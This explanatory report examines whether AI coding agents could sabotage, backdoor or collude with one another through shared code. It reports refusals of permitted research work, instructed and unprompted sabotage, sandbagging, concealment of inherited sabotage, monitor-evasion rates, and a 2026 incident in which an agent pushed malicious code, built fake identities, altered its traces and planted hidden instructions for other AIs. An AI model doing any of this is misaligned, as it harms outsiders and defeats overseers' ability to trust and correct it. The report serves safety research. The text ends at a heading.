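# Could AI systems coordinate or sabotage one another through shared code and artifacts?

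## How one AI system's output becomes another's input

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a large share of new software. They also write its tests, documentation and many of its review comments. When these models were new, a person usually read their output next, often copying a few lines out of a chat window. Today, another AI system often reads it next and builds on it, accepting most of it without checking. This raises the security question of whether one AI system could use the code and text it produces to harm another, or to coordinate with it, without the people in charge noticing.

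### Agents, harnesses and artifacts

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, execute code and act over many steps. For example, an agent can open a faulty billing program, change it, run it and try again if the repair fails, whereas a chatbot can only suggest a repair. Chu (2026) explains in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a plain language model takes one input and returns one output, so a filter on both covers it. But an agent keeps memories between sessions, calls outside tools and exchanges messages with other agents, and harmful text can enter by any of these routes weeks before it has an effect.

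A harness is the software around a model that turns it into an agent by giving it instructions, tools and memory. For example, programmers use a harness called Claude Code to run the AI company Anthropic's Claude models. What an agent can damage depends heavily on its harness, because the harness determines which files and servers the model can reach.

An artifact is anything one system leaves that another may later use, such as code, documentation, a page of instructions, a tool, a dataset, a log, a file name, or a package (a bundle of ready-made code that other programs download). In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They found that 26.6% of users work with "skills", shareable instructions for complex jobs, and that more than 10% manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

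### How much code AI writes

The leading AI laboratories report the highest shares of AI-written code. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google CEO Sundar Pichai said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman put his company's share at roughly 80% and said it was hard to know what AI was not writing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

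Elsewhere the figures are lower and come from surveys. Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals in 2025, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). A 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put the share at 47% of new code, according to Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026). Nobody has measured the share for the software industry as a whole.

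These percentages are not quite comparable, because each company or survey counts different things. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more for their company, but that includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged into production. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier claimed 90%, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true for a minority of teams and that the company-wide average for merged lines was then more like 50%. Google's 75% covers AI-generated code that engineers approved, and Sonar's 42% includes both code that AI wrote and code that it only helped with.

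When an agent opens a file at one of these companies, it finds that a model wrote most of the recent code, quite possibly an earlier version of the same model. For sabotage and coordination, this matters more than the exact share of code written by AI.

Programmers and agents also now produce more code than people can keep up with checking. In all of 2025, they made about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, they were making 275 million a week. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI tools and found that agents turn code review into a bottleneck. Reviews take longer and involve more comments, and a larger share of changes needs revision.

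### One software change from start to finish

Suppose a company's billing program fails on invoices dated the 31st of the month. An engineer describes the fault in a sentence and starts an agent.

The agent first reads the project's instruction file for agents, then the documentation, then the existing billing code. Earlier agents may have written all three, so it may already be relying on other systems' work. If the documentation is six months out of date, the agent may well build on wrong assumptions about what the program does.

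*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product of about a million lines of code, which a handful of engineers built in five months without typing any of it themselves. Codex wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and even the first version of the instruction file. The engineers learned to put everything important into the repository, the shared store of a project's files and their history, because the agents could not see decisions that existed only in a chat thread or in someone's head.

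The agent writes a correction to the billing program, a test that uses an invoice dated the 31st, and a note that explains the cause of the error. Programmers call this bundle a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the shared code.

A second agent, called an AI reviewer, checks the proposal for faults or signs of sabotage. It reads the changed lines and the note, and it counts a passing test in the change's favour, but the agent under review supplied both the note and the test. If the note names the wrong cause and the test checks the wrong thing, the reviewer starts from a mistaken account of the problem. Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge, so Claude very often reviews changes that Claude wrote. In the project that Lopopolo describes, the agent that wrote a change asks other agents for reviews and revises until they all approve. People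 may review the change too, but they don't have to, and agents often merge their own changes.

A third agent then runs the new version and monitors it, relying on the reviewer's approval without rereading the code. It also relies on the logs, the program's record of its own activity, but the first agent's code determines what they contain. If that code records a failed invoice as a success, the third agent can't detect the failure from the logs. Automated checks can also carry instructions from one agent to another. Lopopolo's team had Codex write programs that scan the code for forbidden patterns, with error messages that include repair instructions for the next agent.

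Months later, the code, the note and the review comments may become training data for a new model. Training on this text very slightly shifts the numerical weights that govern everything the new model does, so the text can influence the model without any agent opening the file to act on it. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes two ways text can enter training data. Developers gather most of the material for a model's first, broad training from public sources, so anyone who publishes can contribute to it. The data for later refinement comes mostly from private sources, and tampering with it requires inside access.

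This reliance is reasonable, because an agent that rechecked every document, test and log from scratch would have to redo the whole job.

### Hidden flaws and hidden messages

Sabotage means deliberately making work worse or unsafe while appearing to do it properly. The billing agent would commit sabotage if it repaired the date fault and knowingly left a second fault in its place, under a note that called the work complete. (Banerjee uses "model sabotage" in a narrower sense, for tampering that makes a model itself less capable.)

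A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a program or a model that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. For example, a login page that admits anyone who enters one secret password has a backdoor, and the password is its trigger. Programmers have worried about backdoors for decades. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable form, that could insert a backdoor into other software and into new copies of itself. A model with a backdoor might write sound code for nearly everyone but flawed code when its input contains a certain phrase, and tests that never include the phrase would not reveal the flaw.

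Poisoning is the corruption of the data, tests or examples a system learns from, which changes the system itself. For example, someone might flood public websites with flawed sample code in the hope that a developer will train a model on it. The same effect can occur without an attacker. Banerjee recounts how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had filled the social network X with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its safety restrictions. The model Grok 4 was trained on data from X, and afterwards a short prompt containing the researcher's name was enough to remove its safeguards. By Banerjee's account, nobody had planned this, but it gave a commercial product a working backdoor.

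Steganography is hiding a message inside innocent-looking content so that observers do not notice it. For example, a code comment might read as plain documentation to a person but carry a second meaning for another model. A covert channel is any route by which information passes between systems that were not meant to exchange it, whether or not the message is disguised. Two agents in workspaces meant to be isolated have a covert channel if they can leave each other notes in a shared storage folder, even in plain English. Collusion is two or more systems acting together against the interests of the people they work for. A reviewing agent colludes if it recognises a planted flaw but approves the change to help the agent that planted it.

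### Sabotage, coordination and contamination

Discussions of how AI systems affect one another often conflate sabotage, coordination and contamination. Sabotage is when one system works against another or against its users. Coordination is when systems act together. Contamination is when a flaw or trait passes from one system to another without either intending it.

Coordination between agents is usually harmless and often the goal. The agents in Lopopolo's project divide up work, answer each other's review comments and keep a shared record of plans, all at their engineers' request. Coordination becomes collusion only when it goes against the interests of the people the agents work for. A covert channel is not enough to establish collusion, so in cases like that of the OpenAI agents that coordinated through a shared package server in 2026, what the agents used the channel for matters as much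 as its existence.

Contamination is the most ordinary of the three, and Lopopolo gives an example. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including weak ones, and later runs copied those patterns in turn, though no agent had anything to gain from bad code. For a time the engineers spent every Friday clearing out what they called "AI slop". They then wrote rules for good code into the repository and had agents regularly scan for code that broke them.

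These processes are easy to confuse because any of them can produce the same artifact. Suppose the corrected billing program lacks a check on who may issue refunds. The agent may have copied the omission from older code, or it may have left the check out on purpose, either alone or with a reviewing agent that knowingly let it pass. The code looks the same in each case, so only evidence about how the check came to be missing can separate the explanations: whether the flaw serves some goal, whether the agent concealed it, and whether it disappears when the agent has no such goal. Intent here refers to what produces the behaviour and does not imply consciousness.

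### What deliberate harm would require

For one AI system to deliberately harm another through an artifact, four conditions must all hold. The first system must be able to plant something harmful, it must be disposed to do so, the receiving system must respond to what was planted, and review must miss it. Each condition needs a different kind of evidence, and strong evidence for one does not establish the others.

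Capability, or what a model can do when told to, is the simplest to study. Researchers tell a model to hide a flaw and count how often it succeeds. These experiments don't measure propensity, or what the model does without being told.

To study propensity, researchers have to observe models that haven't been instructed to cause harm, over enough cases to catch behavior that may be rare. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes the results harder to interpret, since a model that behaves well in tests might behave differently elsewhere. A human attacker can also supply the motive for sabotage. In Banerjee's hypothetical scenario, foreign intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding agent, which then writes exploitable bugs into American software. The agent needs no aims other than those it learned from the poisoned data.

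Whether one system responds to another's output can depend on which two systems are involved. Banerjee describes an experiment in which one model passed a preference for owls to another through training data that consisted only of numbers. The effect appeared only when the two models shared a base model, the starting point from which developers train different versions. A positive result for one pair is therefore weak evidence about a pair whose models have different base models.

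The available figures on code review in practice mostly concern honest mistakes. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai service and estimated that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the automated review would have helped. But it would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs, even though nobody had tried to hide them.

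Contamination requires only a recipient that copies what it reads and a review that lets the copy through. No system has to intend it or be able to plant something on purpose, so it occurs in ordinary projects where nobody suspects sabotage. The conditions for deliberate harm also affect one another. A more capable model is likely to be better at both hiding flaws and finding them, and when the same model writes and reviews, the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots.

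## How well models can hide flaws in code when told to

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model, when told to complete a secret harmful task alongside its ordinary work, did so without alerting an AI monitor in 13% to 25% of attempts, depending on the conditions. In 2024 the company's figures were about 1% and 10%. These figures don't show a trend, because the tasks, reviewers and instructions all changed in between. One model's score more than tripled within five months although the model stayed the same.

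### An honest task and a secret one

A code-sabotage test usually gives a model, called the agent, two tasks at once. The main task is ordinary work, such as repairing a program or administering a server. The side task is harmful, such as copying out a password or weakening a firewall. The testers tell the agent to complete both without raising suspicion. The main task provides cover, since neglecting it would itself look odd. Another model, the monitor, reads a record of the agent's actions and rates how suspicious they look. In SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that Anthropic uses regularly, an attempt succeeds only if the agent completes the side task and the monitor's rating stays below a set threshold.

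Testers assign the harmful goal because they would otherwise have very little to measure. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues found no unprompted sabotage in four Claude models, although Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have described agents covertly changing code in experimental scenarios. A test that waited for spontaneous sabotage might run for thousands of attempts without ever testing the monitor. Telling the model to cause harm also tests the monitor more rigorously. If a model can't get past a monitor even when it is trying to, its motives matter much less for that kind of work.

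A high score means that the tested model, with the instructions it was given, can get that kind of sabotage past that monitor. A low score is harder to interpret. The monitor may have caught the model, or the model may have botched the side task, refused it, or done badly on purpose.

Suppose an agent completes the side task in 50 of 100 attempts and the monitor flags 30 of those 50. The score is 20%, because 20 of the 100 attempts succeeded undetected, but the monitor missed 40% of the completed sabotage. If a more competent model completes the side task 90 times and the monitor misses the same proportion, the score rises to 36%, even though the new model is no better at hiding sabotage.

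### Anthropic's 2024 evaluation

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) set up code sabotage as a game between two models. The Attacker tried to slip bugs into a codebase, and the Defender reviewed its work. Bugs that do little harm or are found quickly aren't very informative, so the Attacker won only if it inserted several consequential bugs that stayed in the code for a simulated two weeks and never looked suspicious enough to prompt a closer inspection.

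The Attacker won about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus as the Defender, and about 1% of the time against the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had designed the game to favour the Attacker in several ways and didn't take either figure as a strong sign of current danger. The gap between the two Defenders has held up better than the figures themselves, because later tests have repeatedly shown that the Attacker's success depends on the reviewer.

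No person reviewed code in that game, so Anthropic's evidence about people came from a companion experiment. Participants made fictional business decisions using more material than they could absorb without a model's help, and the model secretly steered them towards the wrong answer. The most aggressive version made correct decisions less likely, but it also made people more suspicious, and the subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. Many participants noticed the sabotage or discovered it when they checked the model's work. Others took the advice without question, and Anthropic thought that apathy or excessive trust might explain the wrong decisions better than the model's skill. Engineers who have many AI-written changes to approve may be too trusting for similar reasons.

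In 2024, Anthropic also tested whether a model acting as a reviewer could sabotage the review. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade conversations for harmfulness, but secretly told it to rate them all as harmless without arousing the suspicion of another model monitoring the process. The harmfulness ratings fell, but the monitoring model's suspicion rose.

### Sabotage in the building of AI models

Ward, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D*, studied this question in machine-learning engineering, where a flaw in the code can become a flaw in a new AI system. They started from MLE-Bench, a benchmark built on public data-science competitions. In a typical task, an agent receives a dataset, writes and runs the code that trains a model, and is scored on the model's predictions. Ward and colleagues added tasks in which the agent has to sabotage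 the model it is building.

Some of these tasks call for a backdoor in the finished model. Others call for a deliberate failure to generalise, where the model does well on the data its developers have and badly on new data. Developers normally check a model on examples kept out of its training, but that check might miss either flaw. The examples are unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger, and they may resemble the training data more than the data the model will be used on. Poor generalisation is also one of the most common accidental failures in machine learning, so an engineer who finds it has little reason to suspect sabotage.

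Ward and colleagues report that the leading agents made "meaningful progress" on the sabotage tasks. This is well short of reliable success, but it shows that the agents' ability extends beyond planting ordinary bugs.

The same study tested sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Agents could lower their MLE-Bench performance to levels the testers specified. This takes more control than doing badly, because an agent that has to get a middling score must have some idea of how good its best work would be.

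Ward and colleagues then had language models monitor the agents for suspicious behaviour. The monitors were good at detecting code sabotage and worse at detecting sandbagging. A likely reason is that a reviewer can find a planted flaw in the code, whereas a sandbagging agent can submit sound code that is worse than it could have written. To recognise this as sabotage, a monitor would need to know what the agent was capable of. Combining the verdicts of several monitors worked well, but Ward and colleagues still doubted that monitoring was reliable enough for high-stakes work.

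Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* had found a similar weakness. Claude models told to sandbag could deliberately underperform in machine-learning experiments and research decisions without being caught by simple AI monitors, which were given a written instruction but no examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to see an example before it could do this effectively, but its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not. Anthropic wasn't yet worried because it judged that people would notice this kind of sandbagging.

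Sandbagging can affect anyone who later uses the work, even if they review it carefully. For example, an agent might deliberately build a tool that catches 70% of security flaws when it could have built one that catches 90%. Every project that adopts the tool gets the lower detection rate, and a reviewer who reads the tool's code line by line will find nothing wrong with it.

### Scores in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was including sabotage tests in the system cards (release reports) for its major models. SHADE-Arena, one of these tests, appears in successive cards, but its results are a poor guide to a trend because Anthropic kept changing the monitor and later changed how hard it worked to bring out each model's best attempt.

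Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts with extended thinking (reasoning that the model writes out before it acts) and 16% without it, according to Savvymonk, a newsletter. For its next tests, Anthropic upgraded the monitor to one based on Opus 4.6 that reasons about the record, according to *SHADE-Arena*, a web page that summarises the tests. Against this monitor, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0–3% of attempts. The more capable Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 4–5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in less than 1%, according to *Covert Capabilities*, a page from the same website.

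In September Anthropic upgraded the monitor again, to Claude Opus 4.8, and gave it the instructions the company uses to monitor its own agents. Scores went up, though a better monitor should have lowered them. When the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16–17% of attempts, and the five-month-old Mythos Preview did equally well.

| When | Model | Monitor | Sabotage completed undetected |
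|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Earlier version | 16–18% |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Based on Opus 4.6 | 0–3% |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Based on Opus 4.6 | 4–5% |
| September 2026 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | 16–17% |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | 16–17% |

The most likely explanation for the rise is that Anthropic ran an automated search for the instructions that made the models stealthiest and reported each model's best result. If so, Mythos Preview already had much of this ability in April, but the tests at that time didn't bring it out. SHADE-Arena's scores are also averages over just 24 tasks, so a few unusually easy or hard tasks can shift the scores.

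In another version of the test, the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, and Mythos 5.1 succeeded about 25% of the time, slightly less often than Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this rate as an upper bound because its own monitors see the reasoning.

LinuxArena, which Redwood Research developed with the company EquiStamp, is closer to real work because the agent operates on an actual Linux machine. On a subset of its tasks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended thinking and 13% with it, the highest rates of any model that Anthropic had released. In its stealthiest setting, it completed the side task about half the time. Together, these figures imply that the monitor missed more than 40% of the sabotage the model carried out. Much of the result came from the search for better instructions, which raised the stealth of every model in the comparison except Claude Sonnet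 5. That model stayed near zero regardless of the instructions. A large majority of attempts still failed in every setting.

Results for the models in between are hard to compare directly. For Mythos 5, released in June, Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, gives rates of 0% and 9.2% under different conditions on a test called Minimal-LinuxBench. The difference between these rates and the September figures is not a reliable measure of progress.

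Anthropic's overall risk ratings have changed less than the scores, and for other reasons. Its report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 called the risk "very low but not negligible". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 kept alignment risk at very low and judged that the model's covert capabilities did not reduce confidence in that assessment. Anthropic raised the rating to low in August, citing recent incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity tests, where the models had not been told to sabotage anything.

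The rating has stayed low since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, and still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. When Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk was still low.

Other companies have published much less. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google described safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro but withheld many of the results, and in *GPT 5.5* called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. The available scores therefore can't be used to rank the companies. If anything, they make the company that publishes look worse, since a GPT or Gemini model without a score may be just as good at sabotage.

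### From a test score to a real risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models partly on the claim that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It notes that the case could fail if models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, or if the relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow. A success rate of 16% or 22% is compatible with the claim if "strong" means reliable. Whether that rate is reassuring depends on how closely the tests resemble the work agents really do.

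The clearest difference is that the model is assigned its goal. A 16% success rate is the chance that sabotage succeeds if the model attempts it, so the actual risk also depends on how often models attempt it, which may be close to never. Developers also have other ways to look for a model with bad aims. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and wrongly flagged neither of two benign ones. However, Anthropic hadn't trained those saboteurs to conceal themselves, and SHADE-Arena requires concealment.

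Assigned goals can also make the danger look smaller than it is. In SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, testers assign a specific harm to each job, and the agent fails unless it causes that harm during that job. An agent with its own aims would not be limited to a particular harm or job.

Test environments are also usually far smaller than a commercial codebase like OpenAI's million-line product. A larger codebase makes sabotage easier in some ways and harder in others. A monitor can take in a small project whole, while a reviewer of a large one sees a few changed lines and has to guess at their effects elsewhere. But the saboteur also has to understand the larger system, and its flaw has to survive rewrites by other agents, nightly automated tests and customer complaints after the review. Anthropic tried to capture some of this in its 2024 game with the two-week rule. SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena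 count an attempt as successful once the monitor has let it through, so they measure evasion better than lasting damage.

The choice of reviewer probably matters most. Stronger reviewers cut the Attacker's wins from 10% to 1% in 2024 and seem to have had much the same effect on Opus 4.6 two years later. A company that reviewed Mythos 5.1's work with a stronger model than Opus 4.8 might well see less than 16% get through, while one that used a weaker model, or none, would see more.

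But the monitors in these tests see the whole record of what the agent did, usually including its reasoning, which most readers of AI-written code do not. An agent at another company that downloads the finished package sees only the package. For harm that spreads between systems through artifacts, the more relevant SHADE-Arena figure is therefore the 25% that Mythos 5.1 scored with its reasoning hidden, and even that monitor saw everything else the agent wrote for its user. Access to the reasoning may also be becoming less useful. Mythos 5.1 was better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview at controlling what appeared in its reasoning when told to, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it is harder to monitor.

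A low success rate is also more reassuring when the harm requires many successes than when it requires only one. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) found the evidence on Claude Opus 4 strongly reassuring about harms that would require long, highly reliable execution while evading detection, but less reassuring about harms that a single action could cause.

Suppose each attempt has a 16% chance of succeeding unnoticed, independently of the others. A plan that needs five successes in a row would work about once in ten thousand tries. But if one success is enough and there are ten opportunities, the chance of at least one is over 80%. These figures are rough because the attempts may not be independent. A monitor that misses a flaw once may miss the same flaw every time, which would make long plans more feasible. An attempt that the monitor catches could also lead the company to withdraw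 the model, ending its remaining opportunities.

A model could avoid detection during testing by misbehaving so rarely that a test of ordinary size would never catch it. Anthropic tested whether models can control how often they act this precisely by asking them to take a particular harmless action 1% of the time. Unless the testers supplied a source of randomness or a procedure, neither Mythos 5.1 nor the other models took the action once in 4,000 samples per setting. Models seem unable to do this without such help for now, though that may change.

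Models' general abilities are still improving quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks whose results are easy to verify. Many of the side tasks in sabotage tests are like this, so newer models will probably complete more of them, whether or not they get better at hiding them. The same progress produces better monitors, but these only help the organisations that pay to run them.

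Finally, a model might score low because it is sandbagging, or deliberately not trying. Mowshowitz raised this in *Claude Opus 4.6* about a related test of whether models could time harmful actions strategically. Anthropic was unsure whether it had drawn out the model's full ability, and Mowshowitz advised scepticism when a model fails such a test, "since its incentive is to fail". For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 800 transcripts and found no sign that it had affected the results, but those transcripts came from tests of chemical, biological and hacking abilities.

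Newer models are also more likely to treat a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this recognition appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, and that Anthropic published little or nothing about how it changed the model's behaviour. Those audits are separate from the sabotage tests, where the instructions already reveal that the model is being tested. Sabotage scores depend on how much effort the model makes, which outside observers cannot determine from the score. Mythos Preview's 4–5% in April looked like a measure of its ability until a better search for instructions produced 16–17%, so it is safer to treat any such score as a minimum.

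## Whether models sabotage code without being told to

The scores in Anthropic's system cards come from tests that order a model to commit sabotage. Researchers test whether models attempt it unasked by giving them ordinary work that would be easy to sabotage, without mentioning harm, and reviewing what the models do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published two rounds of such tests and found no sabotage in either. But in July 2026, during a hacking exercise at UK AISI, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, although nobody had told it to attack one.

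### Tests on research assistants

In both rounds, the model plays a research assistant at a leading AI company and is asked to do safety research. In one kind of scenario, the assistant has to help make a model less inclined to preserve itself. An assistant that objected could produce poor training data or choose a weak method, and the model under study would then change less than the researchers wanted. The scenarios vary the research goal, the method, and whether the model under study is the assistant itself, which might give it a reason to resist.

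Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They built an imitation of Claude Code as Anthropic's staff might use it, with another model simulating the user and the result of every command. An AI judge flagged a few runs as sabotage. People read a sample of the flagged runs and found only false alarms, usually cases where the model had given a sensible reason for a less than ideal choice.

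Two of the four models often refused the work. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 objected to some of the research goals, arguing, for instance, that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. They also objected to helping train themselves without proper human oversight. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help the researchers format some text for the study because the research involved deception. The user can see a refusal and give the job to someone else, so it isn't sabotage. But refusals make the test less informative, because they don't show whether the model would have sabotaged the work if it had accepted.

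The second round avoided most of this problem. Kirk and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 297 scenarios where the model had to carry out a whole task without human help. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. No model sabotaged the research in any scenario. An AI judge flagged a few runs, but human reviewers concluded that those flags were mistakes.

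Finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios is good evidence against frequent sabotage but only weak evidence against rare sabotage. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a model that sabotaged one job in a thousand would sabotage none of the 297 about three times in four. Companies now give agents far more than a thousand jobs, so a model with that rate would probably sabotage some of them.

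The scenarios also cover only one kind of work. Souly and colleagues list code sabotage and data poisoning among the risks they did not test. They add that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of getting away with it, or only under a condition their scenarios did not include.

### Sabotage inherited from another model

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a model would continue sabotage already under way. They had a separate model produce realistic records of an agent sabotaging safety research, cut each record off partway, and gave it to the model under test as its own history. The model could then point out and correct the sabotage or continue it.

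| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Hid it from the user, among continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | No cases |

The last column covers only histories that included explicit reasoning about sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage from such a history, 65% of the time its private reasoning included discussion of the sabotage while the work it handed over looked benign. If it continued these histories at its usual rate of 7%, it both continued and concealed the sabotage in four or five of every hundred runs, compared with well under one for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

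Kirk and colleagues don't know what causes the mismatch. A model that finds deception in its own history may continue it, as it would continue a writing style. That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 faced the same test and rarely hid what they were doing. Whatever the cause, the concealment makes it more important for an AI reviewer to see the model's reasoning.

This situation could arise in real use. On long jobs, a harness periodically condenses an agent's history into a summary so that the agent can keep working, and a company may give that summary to a different model. Suppose one model starts rewriting the billing program and decides to leave out the check on refunds. A second model that takes over with the first one's notes receives this plan along with the code. Kirk and colleagues cite this possibility as a reason for the test, and say it would be better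 for the second model to identify and correct the earlier actions.

A project that uses several models is partly protected if most of them refuse to continue sabotage that another model started. But a low continuation rate doesn't measure how often sabotage is caught. A model might do its own part honestly and never mention that it found a missing check, which leaves the code without that check. The test is also harder to apply where agents pass on only finished files, because the second model has no record of the first one's intentions.

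Continuing sabotage is weaker evidence of bad aims than starting it. The researchers suggest that models that continue it may also be more likely to start it in untested situations, but they call the relationship unclear.

### How cheating in training can lead to sabotage

Research on training suggests that unprompted sabotage could arise from reward hacking. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A model hacks the reward when it earns a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without repairing the program.

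Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers taught a model about reward hacks, some of them through specially written documents, and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and faking agreement with its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code 12% of the time, though nobody had asked it to.

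Ordinary safety training only partly corrected the misbehaviour. After training on chat-style requests, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, probably because a model that has permission to cheat is less likely to learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

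A later paper, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), also reports that misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, and did not rise in training runs where they never learned to. Inoculation prompting lowered misalignment scores almost to the level of models that never cheated. Training a model on documents teaching that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour did not give the same protection. The model adopted the belief and defended it in debate, but still became misaligned.

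According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies may also hide the problem by confining it to particular contexts. A model could then pass a general safety test and misbehave only when something in its input resembled its earlier training. A developer who relies on such tests would find it hard to tell whether the problem had been fixed or just hidden.

The 12% comes from a model that the researchers had made sure knew about reward hacks, and that they studied because it had learned to use them, so it doesn't estimate how often Claude sabotages code for customers. But the model cheated on tasks from real training, and its sabotage targeted a tool for catching cheats. If a company used a detector weakened this way to screen its next model, that model could keep habits that a sound detector would have exposed.

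### The open-source incident of July 2026

The Institute's most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, came from a test in which seven models each attacked simulated computer networks to retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools and show what they could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people or organisations.

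| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a public open-source project. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

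It also targeted other AI systems by leaving hidden instructions where it reasoned that people's AI coding assistants might read and act on them. In a related episode, an agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only inside an isolated environment. The Institute found out separately, on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left and to notify the people it had contacted. They found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several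 cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

The agent deceived people and attacked an outside project without being told to do either. UK AISI concluded that it did so to complete its assigned task. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, which may have encouraged more extreme methods. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went out of bounds. The testers had not told it to leave real people alone, because they had not thought that a model with safety training would need that instruction.

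A saboteur in the research tests would do its own job badly, while Mythos 5 in this case was trying hard to do its job well and was willing to harm outsiders in the process. An open-source project can therefore be at risk from an agent that merely finds it useful, even if the agent has no hostility to the project and no hidden long-term aim.

### Mistake or intent

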